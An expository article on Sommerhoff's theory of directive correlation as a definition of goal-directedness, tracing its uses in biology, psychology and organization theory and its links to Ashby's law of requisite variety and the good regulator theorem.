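This reply depends on how finely we describe the system. The bowl pushes on the ball because the ball slightly compresses the bowl's surface, and the compression takes a tiny fraction of a second to build up. Over such short times, force and distance are not strictly dependent on each other, so the test needs a stated time scale as well as stated variables. According to Suppes, Nagel likewise treated independence as relative to the known laws of nature and did not think this a defect. In 1961 Nagel had observed that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and he left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis.

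### Position and velocity

A pendulum's position and velocity are a harder case than its position and restoring force, because we can hold the bob anywhere and flick it at any speed in either direction, which makes the two variables independent by any standard. If the goal G is for the bob to come to rest at the bottom, the definition still excludes the pendulum, because every combination of position and velocity leads there and the two don't need to be matched.

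The pendulum qualifies again if G is made more precise. A frictionless pendulum just under a metre long takes two seconds to swing there and back. If it is released from rest at a small distance C from the centre, it passes its lowest point half a second later, whatever the value of C. Let G be the condition that the pendulum is at its lowest point at that moment. A quarter of a second after release, its position is E = 0.71C and its velocity is R = −2.22C per second.

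Now combine the velocity that goes with a release at C with the position that goes with a release at C′. A quarter of a second later, the bob is at a distance of

F(r(C), e(C′)) = (C′ − C)/2

from the lowest point. This is zero when the two releases are the same and differs from zero otherwise. For example, a bob with the position from a 20-centimetre release and the velocity from a 10-centimetre release is still 5 centimetres short. The pendulum therefore meets all four conditions, even in their strict form, and the independence requirement as well. Yet nobody would say that it adjusts its velocity in order to reach the bottom on time.

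The obvious remedy is to require a separate mechanism for the response. R must be the state of one part and E the state of something else, and we must be able to break R's dependence on C without breaking E's. For example, the wind still carries the shell sideways if we blindfold the gunner, and the house still loses heat to the cold air if we cut the thermostat's wire. The pendulum doesn't meet this requirement because velocity is the rate at which position changes, so we cannot stop its velocity from depending on the release without also changing its position.

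The separate mechanism has to produce the match between response and environment, and adding complexity is not enough. Bedau imagines a pendulum with an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band whose temperature depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. The pendulum has many separate mechanisms, but none of them matches a response to the bob's circumstances.

This remedy makes the definition less neutral about mechanism, though the link can still consist of nerves, gears or wires. It is much less restrictive than requiring negative feedback, which would exclude the gunner's shell. It is also less restrictive than the proposal of the biologist Ernst Mayr, who, as Lee and McShea explain, reserved goal-directedness proper for systems governed by an internal program. Nagel objected that a program is not sufficient, because the knee-jerk reflex has one but does not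 persist towards any goal.

The independence requirement means that we can't apply the definition without knowing something about how a system is divided into parts. This is a problem for anyone who wants a purely behavioural definition. In his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, Suppes agrees with Nagel that we attribute goal-directedness to behaviour without being able to examine any program behind it. The requirement is less of a problem for Sommerhoff, because his definition already required us to know how the response and the environment each depend on C.

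The independence requirement must not be too strict, either. If C had to reach the response by a route that bypassed the environment, a thermostat would fail the requirement, because it reacts to cold weather only after the room has begun to lose heat. It is enough that somebody could cut the link to the heater.

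## Degree, time span and nesting

A thermostat can replace the heat a house loses only up to the heater's capacity. In the earlier example, a 6-kilowatt heater holds the house at 20 degrees until the outside temperature falls to −10, and an 8-kilowatt heater would hold it there until −20. Both systems meet the definition, but the one with the larger heater does so over a larger set of outside temperatures. Sommerhoff used the size of this set, the variation range, as the degree of directive correlation, so one system can be more goal-directed than another.

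The comparison is easy when one range contains the other. The larger heater copes with every temperature that the smaller one copes with, and with some that it doesn't, so the ranking doesn't depend on how we measure temperature. When neither range contains the other, the ranking can depend on the measure, even if both ranges concern the same variable. Suppose one anti-aircraft gun can allow for aircraft speeds from 100 to 150 metres per second and another for speeds from 150 to 210. The second gun has the wider range, 60 against 50. But if we describe the same aircraft by the time they take to fly a kilometre, the first gun has the wider range. It covers times from 6.7 to 10 seconds, a range of 3.3, while the second covers times from 4.8 to 6.7 seconds, a range of 1.9.

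The ranges of two different variables don't even share a unit. If one gunner can correct for strong winds but only at a single distance, and another can correct for many distances but only in still air, the range of winds is measured in metres per second and the range of distances in metres. Counting the variables doesn't help much, because we can describe the wind as one variable with a strength and a direction, or as two, a headwind and a crosswind.

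One could weight each value of C by how often it occurs, which puts every variable on the same scale. The degree would then be the proportion of actual situations in which the system succeeds. In a mild port where the temperature never falls below zero, both heaters would score 100 per cent. In an inland town where a fifth of winter days are colder than −10, the smaller heater would score 80. Moving the smaller heater from the port to the town would therefore make its thermostat less goal-directed, which is odd if the degree is meant to describe the thermostat. The gun jammed at an aim of −3 would also score 90 per cent at the site where the wind is usually 1, so we would have to subtract the best fixed response's score. Later measures of optimization in bits also need a choice of weights.

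The range also depends on how strictly we define the goal, so a wide range can mean a capable system or an easy goal. The gunner who aims at −3C + C² misses by C² metres. If the target extends 1 metre to each side, this gunner hits in winds from −1 to 1, while a gun fixed at zero hits only in winds from −0.33 to 0.33. If the target extends 4 metres, the gunner hits in winds from −2 to 2, and the fixed gun from −1.33 to 1.33. The larger target doubles the gunner's range but reduces the gunner's advantage over the fixed gun from three times the range to one and a half times.

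### The back-reference period

The *back-reference period* is the time from the coenetic variable (t0) to the response (t1). For the anti-aircraft gunner, it is the few seconds between observing the aircraft's speed and firing. It doesn't include the ten seconds of the shell's flight, which come after t1.

Sommerhoff used this period to distinguish three kinds of adaptation that biologists often discuss under one name. Some responses fit what happened a moment ago, some what happened earlier in the organism's life, and some the conditions in which its ancestors lived. The same four variables describe all three kinds.

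| | Immediate behaviour | Learning within a life | Evolution across generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Catching a ball | Speaking the local language | Fur colour in desert mice |
| C | The ball's speed and direction as it leaves the bat | The language spoken around a young child | The colour of the ground where the ancestors lived |
| R | Where the hand is | The language the child speaks later | The colour of the fur |
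| E | Where the ball is | The language other people speak by then | The colour of the ground now |
| G | A catch | Other people understand | Owls overlook the mouse |
| Back-reference period | About a second | Years | Many generations |

The fielder's hand and the ball arrive at the same place because both depend on how the ball left the bat.

In the language example, the child's speech and the neighbours' speech match because both depend on what the community spoke some years before. A child who grows up speaking Portuguese in Lisbon would have spoken Japanese if raised in Osaka, and neither language would be much use in the other city. The variation range is very large, since a healthy infant can learn any of the world's several thousand languages. Bodily development can follow the same pattern. Some water fleas grow a pointed helmet if they detect chemicals from predators while they are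 young. Predators present in the pond at that stage tend to be there later, when the helmet makes the flea harder to eat.

The rock pocket mouse lives in the deserts of the south-western United States and northern Mexico. Populations on pale sand and rock mostly have pale fur, and several populations on dark lava have dark fur. An owl finds a mouse more easily when its fur contrasts with the ground. The alternative values of C actually occur in this case, because neighbouring populations live on both kinds of ground.

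A longer back-reference period gives the environment more time to change, so E may no longer depend on C. Ground can keep its colour for thousands of years, but the path of a ball is a poor guide to anything a minute later. The useful length of a response's back-reference period therefore depends on how long its surroundings preserve the effects of C.

### Does natural selection fit the definition?

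The mice appear to meet the four conditions. The ground could have been a different colour, which would have changed both the ground today and, after enough generations, the fur. Dark fur on lava and pale fur on sand both hide a mouse, while the opposite pairings expose it. The independence requirement also holds, since anyone can put a mouse of either colour on either ground. The response also has a separate mechanism, because without owls and other predators, fur colour could stop following the colour of the ground, but the lava would stay dark.

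But an individual mouse does not change its colour to match the ground. It inherits its colour and would keep it if moved to the other habitat, so it resembles a jammed gun.

Suppose an army has a large battery of jammed guns, stuck at aims of 3, 0, −3 and −6, and scraps every gun that misses. After a season of firing in a steady wind of 1, only the guns at −3 remain. If the wind had been 2, only those at −6 would have remained. None of the guns ever moved, but the battery's aim depends on the wind as the gunner's aim did. Natural selection works in a similar way, except that the surviving mice also breed. The population, or the line of descent, is the system that responds, and its response is the colour of most of its members.

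Another difficulty is that r(C) gives a definite response for every value of C, but the colour of the ground determines only the probability of each response. Selection can only favour colours that already exist, just as a battery that never had a gun at −6 could not adapt to a wind of 2. If the mutation for dark fur occurs once in a million births and 10,000 mice are born in each generation, the first dark mouse will take about a hundred generations to appear on average, and it may then die young by accident. Two identical populations on identical lava could therefore differ in colour for a long time.

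Natural selection therefore fits the definition when we take the population as the system and the necessary variants are available. For small populations or rare mutations, it fits only approximately, and we would have to rewrite the third condition in terms of probability. The fur matches the ground because owls ate conspicuous mice in the past, so fitting the definition does not imply that evolution has an aim of its own.

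### Correlations within correlations

A long-term correlation often produces the rule that a short-term one follows. The gunner in the crosswind aims 3 metres to the side for each unit of wind, which is correct only for shells that drift by 3 metres. More generally, suppose the gunner corrects by k metres per unit of wind and the shell drifts by d. The aim is R = −kC, the drift is E = dC, and the shot lands

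(d − k)C

metres to the right of the centre. It hits in every wind if k equals d. A gunner who has learned to use k = 3 and then receives heavier shells with d = 2 will land each shot C metres to the left, and will hit the centre only in still air.

Learning the right value of k is itself a directive correlation, with a back-reference period of weeks instead of seconds. Its coenetic variable is the type of shell that the depot begins to supply. The shell type determines both how far later shells drift and, through practice, how far the gunner corrects. The focal condition, which is the goal of the learning, is that k equals d, and this is required for the aim to match every wind.

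Snowshoe hares show directive correlation over both a single year and evolutionary time. They turn white in autumn in response to the shortening days, and most live where snow normally follows. The time of year influences both the coat and the snow, so the two match within a year. The date of the change suits the winters of the past, when selection favoured hares that changed at about the right time. If the snow now comes several weeks later, the hares still respond to day length and are white while the ground is brown. The long-term correlation between the date of the change and the date of the snow has then failed, and the yearly correlation between coat and snow fails with it.

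Correlations can also nest within a single action. A monkey fleeing from a leopard has to place each hand where there is a branch. The position of the hand is the response, the position of the branch is the environmental variable, and a firm grip is the focal condition. A series of firm grips takes the monkey up the tree, and climbing the tree is the appropriate response to a leopard. The focal condition of each small correlation is thus part of the response in a larger one.

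Sommerhoff defined *coordination* as directive correlation in which the environmental variable is another part of the same organism. When a person opens a jar, one hand twists the lid while the other stops the jar from turning. The two forces have to match, and both depend on an earlier signal from the brain about how hard to twist. The arms could exert other combinations of force, but the jar would then spin or slip. *Integration* applies to a larger set of correlations whose separate focal conditions all contribute to a further focal condition. Sommerhoff regarded a living organism as a hierarchy of this kind, with survival and reproduction near the top. This suits his original problem because it relates the many purpose-like activities of one body to each other without assuming that the body contains anything besides atoms.

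His later work on the brain continued this approach. Suppose a mouse runs behind a wall and a cat goes to wait at the other end. The cat can no longer see the mouse, so something in its brain must preserve the effect of the mouse's earlier movement until the cat acts. It is natural to call that state a representation of the mouse, and many different actions can depend on its accuracy. By 1994 Sommerhoff argued that three categories of internal representation could account for the basic features of consciousness, and that he could define each category in physical and functional terms. These features included awareness of the surroundings, of the self and of one's own thoughts and feelings, in the ordinary sense that people also apply to animals without language. He also included the subjective quality of experience. That is a much bigger step, because a matching relation can explain why the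 cat waits in the right place without explaining why seeing the mouse feels like anything.

### Uses in psychology and organization theory

The separation of time spans appealed to psychologists who wanted to study learning as a form of adaptation. Timothy Johnston and Michael Turvey used Sommerhoff's scheme in *A sketch of an ecological metatheory for theories of learning* (1980), which outlines what a theory of learning should explain. They wanted to start from the relation between an animal and its surroundings and what the animal needs to learn there. Much earlier research had looked for general laws of learning that would hold for any animal and any task. On the ecological view, learning adjusts an animal to features of its surroundings that change too quickly for evolution to follow, so it belongs in the same framework as evolution and development.

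Sommerhoff's influence on John Bowlby, the psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, is more doubtful. The Wellcome Collection's copy of *Analytical Biology* came from Bowlby and contains his signature and annotations. A chapter on instinctive behaviour in *Attachment and loss* (Bowlby, 1969) moves from control systems to a section called "Adaptation: system and environment", a subject close to Sommerhoff's. But owning the book and writing under a similar heading don't show that Sommerhoff influenced him, especially since Bowlby could have found both ideas in many other biologists and engineers.

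Organization theorists made more lasting use of the idea. According to *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD*, a history of sociotechnical systems design, Fred Emery and others at the Tavistock Institute in London first took their systems thinking largely from the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. Later, when they needed a better account of a system's environment, they drew on Sommerhoff and the psychologists Isidor Chein and Andras Angyal.

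Emery and Eric Trist published *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments* in 1965. They classified environments by their causal texture, meaning how the parts of an environment affect each other. Emery (1980) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that he would have preferred to number the four types, but Trist persuaded him that people would need descriptive labels. The labels run from "placid, randomized" environments to "turbulent fields". By 1980 the paper had more than 220 citations.

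Emery chose the papers in *Systems thinking*, the 1969 collection that includes Sommerhoff's chapter, for their relevance to management. In his introduction, which Ing (2023) reproduces in *Introduction, “Systems Thinking”*, he asks what kind of systems thinking managing organizations requires. He placed Sommerhoff's chapter among papers on the properties of open systems, which exchange matter or energy with their surroundings, and his own paper with Trist in the next part, on environments.

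Emery later used Sommerhoff's concept to connect the two subjects. *Fifty Years On* (2026) describes the theory with four kinds of link, numbering the system 1 and the environment 2. L11 covers links within the system, L12 the system's effects on the environment, L21 the environment's effects on the system, and L22 links among parts of the environment. In 1977 Emery defined L22 as an extended social field of directive correlations.

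For example, when the price of flour rises, a bakery and its rival across the street both raise the price of their bread. To keep its customers, the first bakery has to set a price that fits both the rival's price and the cost of flour. The rival is in the same position, so each bakery's response is part of the other's environment. When many firms, customers and public bodies respond to each other, a manager can no longer treat E as a simple function of C. In a turbulent field, the surroundings may change so fast that nothing the manager can observe at t0 determines them at t1, as with the gunner and the sudden gust.

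### Attempts to measure it

*Fifty Years On* credits the 1977 formulation with allowing much greater "precision and quantification". The formulation does make clear what one would have to quantify. For the bakery, one would need the range of flour prices over which it keeps its customers, and evidence that a fixed price would have lost them. Neither the Emerys' work nor the ecological theory of learning seems to have produced a measured variation range. Researchers in both fields have used directive correlation mainly to decide which variables matter and how they depend on each other.

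Physiologists have measured such ranges without using Sommerhoff's terms. Small arteries in the brain narrow when blood pressure rises and widen when it falls, so blood flow stays nearly steady. The traditional textbook limits of this response are average pressures of about 60 and 150 millimetres of mercury, though they vary between people. In his terms, C is the pressure some seconds earlier, R is the width of the arteries, E is the pressure now, and G is a steady flow. The arteries' width and the pressure are independent, because a drug can widen the arteries at any pressure. After some severe head injuries the arteries no longer adjust, and the flow rises and falls with the pressure, which confirms that a fixed width would not keep the flow steady.

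Measurement is harder when nobody can set the value of C. *Final models* shows what one can still learn from observation. In its example of the heated room, the weather and the heating are independent at first, but once an agent tries to keep the room warm, a record of both will show a dependence. An agent who cares only about the electricity bill would respond to the bill instead, so different goals predict different statistical patterns. But with only two kinds of weather, such a record cannot show how cold it would have to get before the heating failed, so it gives little information about the variation range.

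Lee and McShea's measures of persistence and plasticity come closest to measuring degrees of goal-directedness directly. Sommerhoff began with conditions that a goal-directed system must meet, whereas Lee and McShea postpone the search for necessary and sufficient conditions because philosophers have not agreed on any. They conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has at least two partly independent components.

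If that is right, a single ranking of systems may not exist. One torpedo might return to its course after nine disturbances out of ten but find a ship only from within 500 metres, while another returns after six out of ten but can find a ship from 5 kilometres. An overall score would depend on how much weight we gave to recovering from disturbances and to finding ships from far away. Comparing ranges of variation in different variables raises the same problem.

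Plasticity is the component closer to the variation range, because both concern success from different starting conditions. Persistence has no counterpart in Sommerhoff's four conditions. A shell that a gust pushes off course doesn't turn back towards the aircraft, so its flight shows no persistence, although the gunner's aim was directively correlated with the aircraft's motion.

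## Ashby's version and the limits it puts on a regulator

Even a skilled gunner who can choose between only two aims cannot hit the centre of the target in four different winds. Sommerhoff's conditions don't directly address such limits, because they describe systems that already match their surroundings. Ashby used the same scheme to work out what a regulator needs to succeed, and he expressed part of the answer as an amount of information.

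### Sommerhoff's scheme as five sets

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) matched his own terms with Sommerhoff's, with the caution "If I am not misinterpreting him". He equated Sommerhoff's environment with a table that gives the outcome of every combination of disturbance and response. In 1970 Conant and Ashby instead treated the environment as a set of events, and the table as a function of those events and the response. This is closer to Sommerhoff, because his environmental variable changes with the coenetic variable, while a table of outcomes stays the same.

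| Conant and Ashby's set | Sommerhoff's term | The gun in the crosswind |
|---|---|---|
| D, the disturbances | Coenetic variable C | The wind |
| S, events in the system under regulation | Environmental variable E | The drift of the shot |
| R, events in the regulator | Response R | The aim |
| Z, all possible outcomes | No separate term | Every possible landing point |
| G, the good outcomes | Focal condition G | Landing at the centre |

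Let ψ be the function that gives the outcome for each pair of response and environment. With r(C) and e(C) as before, a regulator is good if

ψ(r(C), e(C)) is in G for every C.

This is Sommerhoff's requirement that every resulting pair succeed, with success defined as membership of G instead of F = 0. Conant and Ashby write it in the algebra of sets, where the regulator's rule must be a subset of the acceptable pairs of disturbance and response. They must also require the rule to assign a response to every disturbance, because otherwise an empty rule would pass by containing no wrong responses.

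Since ψ assigns an outcome to every pair, the scheme assumes that every pair is possible, which is Sommerhoff's orthogonality. But the scheme doesn't require a separate mechanism for the response, so the pendulum that always reaches its lowest point on time counts as a good regulator.

Conant and Ashby wrote that the formulation had withstood 20 years' scrutiny and "undoubtedly covers the great majority of cases of accepted regulation". They cite no critic of Sommerhoff, so it is unclear what scrutiny they meant. Their claim is also about regulation, where people usually agree beforehand on which outcomes are good. A definition can cover all those cases and still count the pendulum as goal-directed.

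### The law of requisite variety

Ashby derived his best-known result from a game. One player picks a disturbance, the other sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. Suppose no response leads to the same outcome after two different disturbances. The gun in the crosswind meets this condition, because a shot fired with the same aim lands at a different point in each of the four winds.

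Each landing point can then occur only once for each aim. A gunner with two aims can produce the same landing point in at most two winds, so four winds produce at least two landing points. In general, d disturbances and n responses result in at least d/n different outcomes. Ashby called this the *law of requisite variety*, where the variety of something is the number of different values it can take. The next table shows what gunners with different sets of aims can do.

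| Aims available (m) | Aim chosen in winds −1, 0, 1, 2 | Landing points (m) | Different landing points | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −3, 0, 3, 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 and −3 | 0, 0, −3, −3 | −3, 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 and −3 | 0, −3, 0, −3 | −3, −3, 3, 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 and −3 | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 0, 3, 0, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 0, −3 and −6 | 3, 0, −3, −6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 |

The gunner with aims of 0 and −3 can reduce the landing points to two, the fewest the law allows, but only by missing the centre every time. The law sets a minimum number of different outcomes but does not determine which outcomes they are.

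Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Four winds have 2 bits of variety and two aims have 1 bit, so at least 1 bit remains in the outcome. Ashby summed this up as "only variety can destroy variety".

Sometimes the surroundings absorb part of the disturbance. If a single response can lead to the same outcome after as many as k different disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls to d/(kn). If we record only hits and misses, and the target extends 7 metres to each side, an aim of 0 hits the target in all four winds, so k is 4 and one aim is enough. If the target extends only 4 metres, k is 3, so any single aim misses in at least one wind, but two aims can cover all four. Ashby's example of passive protection is the tortoise's shell, which reduces the effect of many different blows and bites to almost nothing without any response from the tortoise. His example of active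 defence is a fencer without armour, who has to parry each thrust differently.

Counting responses isn't quite enough, because a gunner who picks one of four aims at random has as many responses as a competent one. Ashby therefore gave a second version in terms of *entropy*, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. Four equally likely winds have an entropy of 2 bits, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. Write H(R|C) for the uncertainty that remains about the response once we know the wind. The joint uncertainty of wind and response is the same whichever we learn first, so

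H(C) + H(R|C) = H(R) + H(C|R).

The condition about repeated outcomes now becomes the condition that, for a known response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the wind, or H(Z|R) ≥ H(C|R). Since learning the response cannot on average increase our uncertainty about the outcome, H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R). Putting these together gives

H(Z) ≥ H(C) − [H(R) − H(R|C)].

The bracket is the information that the response carries about the wind. For the competent gunner it is 2 bits, so the outcome can be certain. For the random aimer it is zero, because the aim doesn't depend on the wind. The random aimer's landing points have an entropy of about 2.7 bits, which is worse than the 2 bits of a jammed gun. This information is necessary for steady results but doesn't guarantee them. The aim of the beginner who corrects in the wrong direction also carries 2 bits about the wind, but the shots still land at four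 different points.

A regulator can't remove more uncertainty than it can carry as a communication channel. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's bridge can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together, these orders can carry about 6.3 bits per second. If these controls are normally sufficient, the threats to the ship from gusts, traffic and shoals can't normally exceed that rate. Shannon had already proved a similar limit on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. Ashby explained the connection in his 1958 paper *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*.

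Ashby's law of requisite variety sets an upper limit on Sommerhoff's degree of directive correlation. Under Sommerhoff's strict fourth condition, every value of C needs its own response, so the variation range can't contain more values than the system has responses. Measuring variety in bits also gives us a common unit for variables as different as wind and distance, though we still have to decide how finely to divide each variable or how probable each value is.

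Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argues that the law of requisite variety is a "limited tautology" and that treating it as an empirical truth can lead designers to miss good ways of controlling a system. Ashby would have accepted much of this. He compared the law to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot, and wrote that it owes nothing to experiment. Whether the table describes a particular case does depend on experience. Ashby also reckoned that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only one man-power. But nobody has written down the table for a dictatorship, and one order can have the same effect in thousands of different circumstances, which makes k very large.

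### Reacting to the cause or to the error

A good regulator keeps the disturbance from showing in the variable it controls. Ashby remarks that if he can tell from the heat of an air-conditioned room that it is getting hot outside, the air-conditioner is failing. This is a problem for a regulator whose only information about the weather comes from the room's temperature, because the better it works, the less information it gets.

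Conant and Ashby distinguish *error-controlled* regulation, which reacts to a deviation that has already occurred, from *cause-controlled* regulation, which reacts to the disturbance itself. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Yet when ice-cold air blows past the cow, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling. This happens because the cow senses the cold at its skin and produces heat before its blood cools, with the brain centre serving only as a reserve.

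They conclude that error control can never reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero, while cause control can in principle be perfect. The house that loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air shows why. Suppose its heater gives 2 kilowatts when the room is at 20 degrees and another kilowatt for every degree below that. The room stays at 20 degrees when it is 10 outside, but settles at 18.3 when it is 0 and at 16.7 when it is −10. The heater gives the extra heat needed in colder weather only while the room is below 20, so the room has to stay below 20. A heater with a sensor on the outside wall could supply exactly 200 watts for each degree the outside air is below 20 and hold the room at 20 throughout.

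A more elaborate thermostat that keeps increasing the heat while the room is too cold will eventually bring the room back to exactly 20 degrees in steady weather. The room still has to cool first, so Conant and Ashby's conclusion holds for the whole record of temperatures, though not for the final temperature.

They call error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method", which seems too harsh. The heater with the outdoor sensor is perfect only if nothing but the outside temperature affects the room's temperature. If somebody opens a window, it keeps supplying the same heat while the room gets colder, whereas an ordinary thermostat responds without having to detect the window. The cow has both kinds of control, and so do many engineered systems, because cause control prevents errors from the disturbances it can sense and error control reduces those that remain.

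Both kinds can satisfy Sommerhoff's definition, since C may affect the response either directly or by way of the environment.

### The good regulator theorem

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claims much more than a limit on information. They thought designers had regarded a model of the system as merely helpful, and wanted to prove that it was necessary. They also concluded that a brain, insofar as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

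For the proof, they dropped the good set G from the test of success and defined a regulator as optimal if it makes H(Z), the entropy of the outcome, as small as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator's responses are a function of the events in the system it regulates or, in Sommerhoff's terms, that R is a function of E.

The proof assumes that each state of the environment has a fixed probability and that the regulator may choose its response at random, with set probabilities for each state. Conant and Ashby first show that if an optimal regulator sometimes uses two different responses in the same state, both must lead to the same outcome. If they led to different outcomes, we could move some probability from the response with the rarer outcome to the one with the more common outcome. Making unequal probabilities more unequal always lowers the entropy, so the regulator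 could not have been optimal.

For example, suppose all four winds are equally likely and the gunner always hits except in a wind of 1. In that wind, the gunner tosses a coin to choose between the correct aim of −3 and an aim of 0, which lands the shot 3 metres to the right. Seven shots in eight hit, and the entropy of the outcomes is 0.54 bits. If the gunner always aims at −3 in that wind, the entropy falls to zero.

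The remaining step removes random choices that don't affect the outcome. Suppose the target extends 4 metres to each side and we record only hits and misses. In a wind of 1, aims of −3 and 0 both hit. A gunner who tosses a coin between them is optimal, but Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. The gunner can use one of the two aims every time and still hit. Doing the same for every state of the environment gives a rule with exactly one response for each state, which is the function the theorem requires.

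Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't establish the claim in their paper's title, because the coin-tossing gunner is optimal and isn't a model. Conant and Ashby admit in their comments on the proof that some optimal regulators are not models, but write that all of these are unnecessarily complex.

### A weak sense of "model"

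The bigger problem is that a regulator needs very little to count as a model in this sense. A gun clamped at an aim of 0 always hits a target that extends 7 metres to each side. If we record only hits and misses, the gun is optimal, and no regulator could be simpler. Its aim is also a function of the drift, the constant function 0, so the gun counts as a model of the drift even though its aim carries no information about the drift. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) makes this point about constant regulators and concludes that the theorem is a neat result about entropy from which we learn little about models. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the theorem correct but trivial.

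Sommerhoff's fourth condition, which Conant and Ashby left out, would have excluded the clamped gun. The strict form of this condition pairs each response with exactly one state of the environment, so anyone who knew the rule could infer the drift from the gun's aim. Strict directive correlation produces something more like a model than the 1970 theorem does, but it is still only a correspondence between two lists of values, and the gun doesn't have to contain anything that resembles the wind.

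Replacing G with entropy causes another problem, because entropy measures how much outcomes vary, not whether they fall in G. The gunner with the damaged sight, whose shots all land 5 metres to the right, has an outcome entropy of zero. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that holds a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit, which would kill anyone inside but counts as excellent regulation by the entropy test.

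The best-known criticism comes from the mathematician John Wentworth. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he says Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematical paper he has seen. In his view, it shows at most that an optimal regulator behaves as if it first worked out the state of the system and then chose its response, which leaves open whether it does so internally. He also points out that Conant and Ashby describe a regulator that observes the disturbance, but write the proof for one that observes the state of the system directly. It is as if a gunner who feels the wind were replaced by one who can see the drift before firing.

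People still cite the theorem in its strong form. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that regulation requires an internal model but denies that such a model is enough for consciousness. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

### Repairs

Wentworth's simplest repair covers a regulator that observes only part of what matters. Suppose a gunner judges the wind sometimes from a flag and sometimes from smoke. If a certain flag position and a certain slant of smoke imply the same probabilities for the four winds, the simplest optimal gunner aims the same way after seeing either. The regulator's response then depends only on how probable the observation makes each state of the system.

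He proved this for regulators that maximize expected utility, the average value of the outcome, and was unsure whether it also held for those that minimize entropy. We can find the best response to each observation separately when maximizing expected utility, but not when minimizing entropy. For example, the gunner with aims of 0 and −3 can land every shot at one of two points only by choosing the aim in still air to suit where the shot lands in a wind of −1. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves the result for entropy too. It also notes that theorems of this kind concern a regulator's inputs and outputs and do not determine its internal structure.

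Wentworth's main theorem does constrain what is inside the regulator. Suppose a morning crew observes the weather and leaves a note for an evening crew, which learns only at the last moment which shells to fire. If there is only one kind of shell, the note can just give an aim. If different shells drift by different amounts, a single aim isn't enough, and the evening crew may need to know how probable each wind is. Wentworth assumes that for any two different sets of probabilities, there is some possible task on which the best responses differ. The shortest note that allows the best response to every task then contains exactly the wind probabilities, in some code.

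This is a much better reason to speak of a model, because it concerns what the regulator stores. It also fits Sommerhoff's later interest in the brain, since a cat waiting for a mouse behind a wall may have to use the same memory for several actions. But the theorem assumes exactly optimal decisions and the least possible storage, and few animals or machines can achieve either.

Another approach concerns only how much information good regulation requires. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains a 2004 theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. A regulator can reduce entropy by at most the amount that the best "blind" regulator could, whose actions do not depend on the state of the environment, plus the information its own actions carry about the environment. Earplugs reduce noise blindly, while noise-cancelling headphones have to detect the incoming sound to produce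 its inverse.

In the post's main example, a computer picks five binary digits at random and a player also enters five. If the two strings match, the output is five zeros, and otherwise it is the computer's string. The output's entropy is at least 4.94 bits if the player sees nothing, 4.63 if the player sees the first two digits and guesses the rest, and zero if the player sees all five. The comparison with a blind regulator serves much the same purpose as the weaker form of Sommerhoff's fourth condition, which concerns whether a fixed response would have done as well. The comparison correctly handles the clamped gun, which needs no information because it does no better than a blind regulator can.

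Virgo and colleagues kept the claim that every good regulator has a model but changed what "model" means. They start with an agent and an environment that affect each other step by step, and a set of joint states that count as good. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting states, the pair stays in that set forever. An observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a "belief" about which states the environment may be in.

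Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. The room warms by one degree per minute with the heater on and cools by one with it off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Once the cycle has started, the room is always at 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. We can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. A minute later, somebody with that belief would expect 20 or 21, and a reading of 21 would rule out 20. The thermostat then switches to "off", which we interpret as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21. Virgo and colleagues allow the new belief to be vaguer than it could be, and it is never false.

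Virgo and colleagues' theorem holds for every regulator that is good by their definition, without assumptions about simplicity or perfect observation. It therefore implies that even a doorstop has a model. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer has to give it the same belief at all times, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues accept this implication and reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always start by building a model. If a doorstop qualifies, the important difference is how much the belief changes with events, which they leave for later work to measure.

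Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, measures regulation by how far the record of outcomes can be compressed. A competent gunner's record is a row of zeros, which a very short computer program can print, while a jammed gun's record is as irregular as the weather. If Δ is the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the shortest such program, the probability of any particular combination of world and regulator is at most proportional to

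2^(M − Δ),

where M is the information the two have in common. With a Δ of 20 bits, this limit is about a million times lower for a pair with nothing in common than for a pair that shares 20 bits. The result assumes that simple programs are more probable to begin with, however. A high wall that shields the range from an irregular wind also produces a row of zeros, and it contains hardly any information about the wind. Ruffini's bound makes this combination improbable in advance, but that is little help to somebody who can see the wall.

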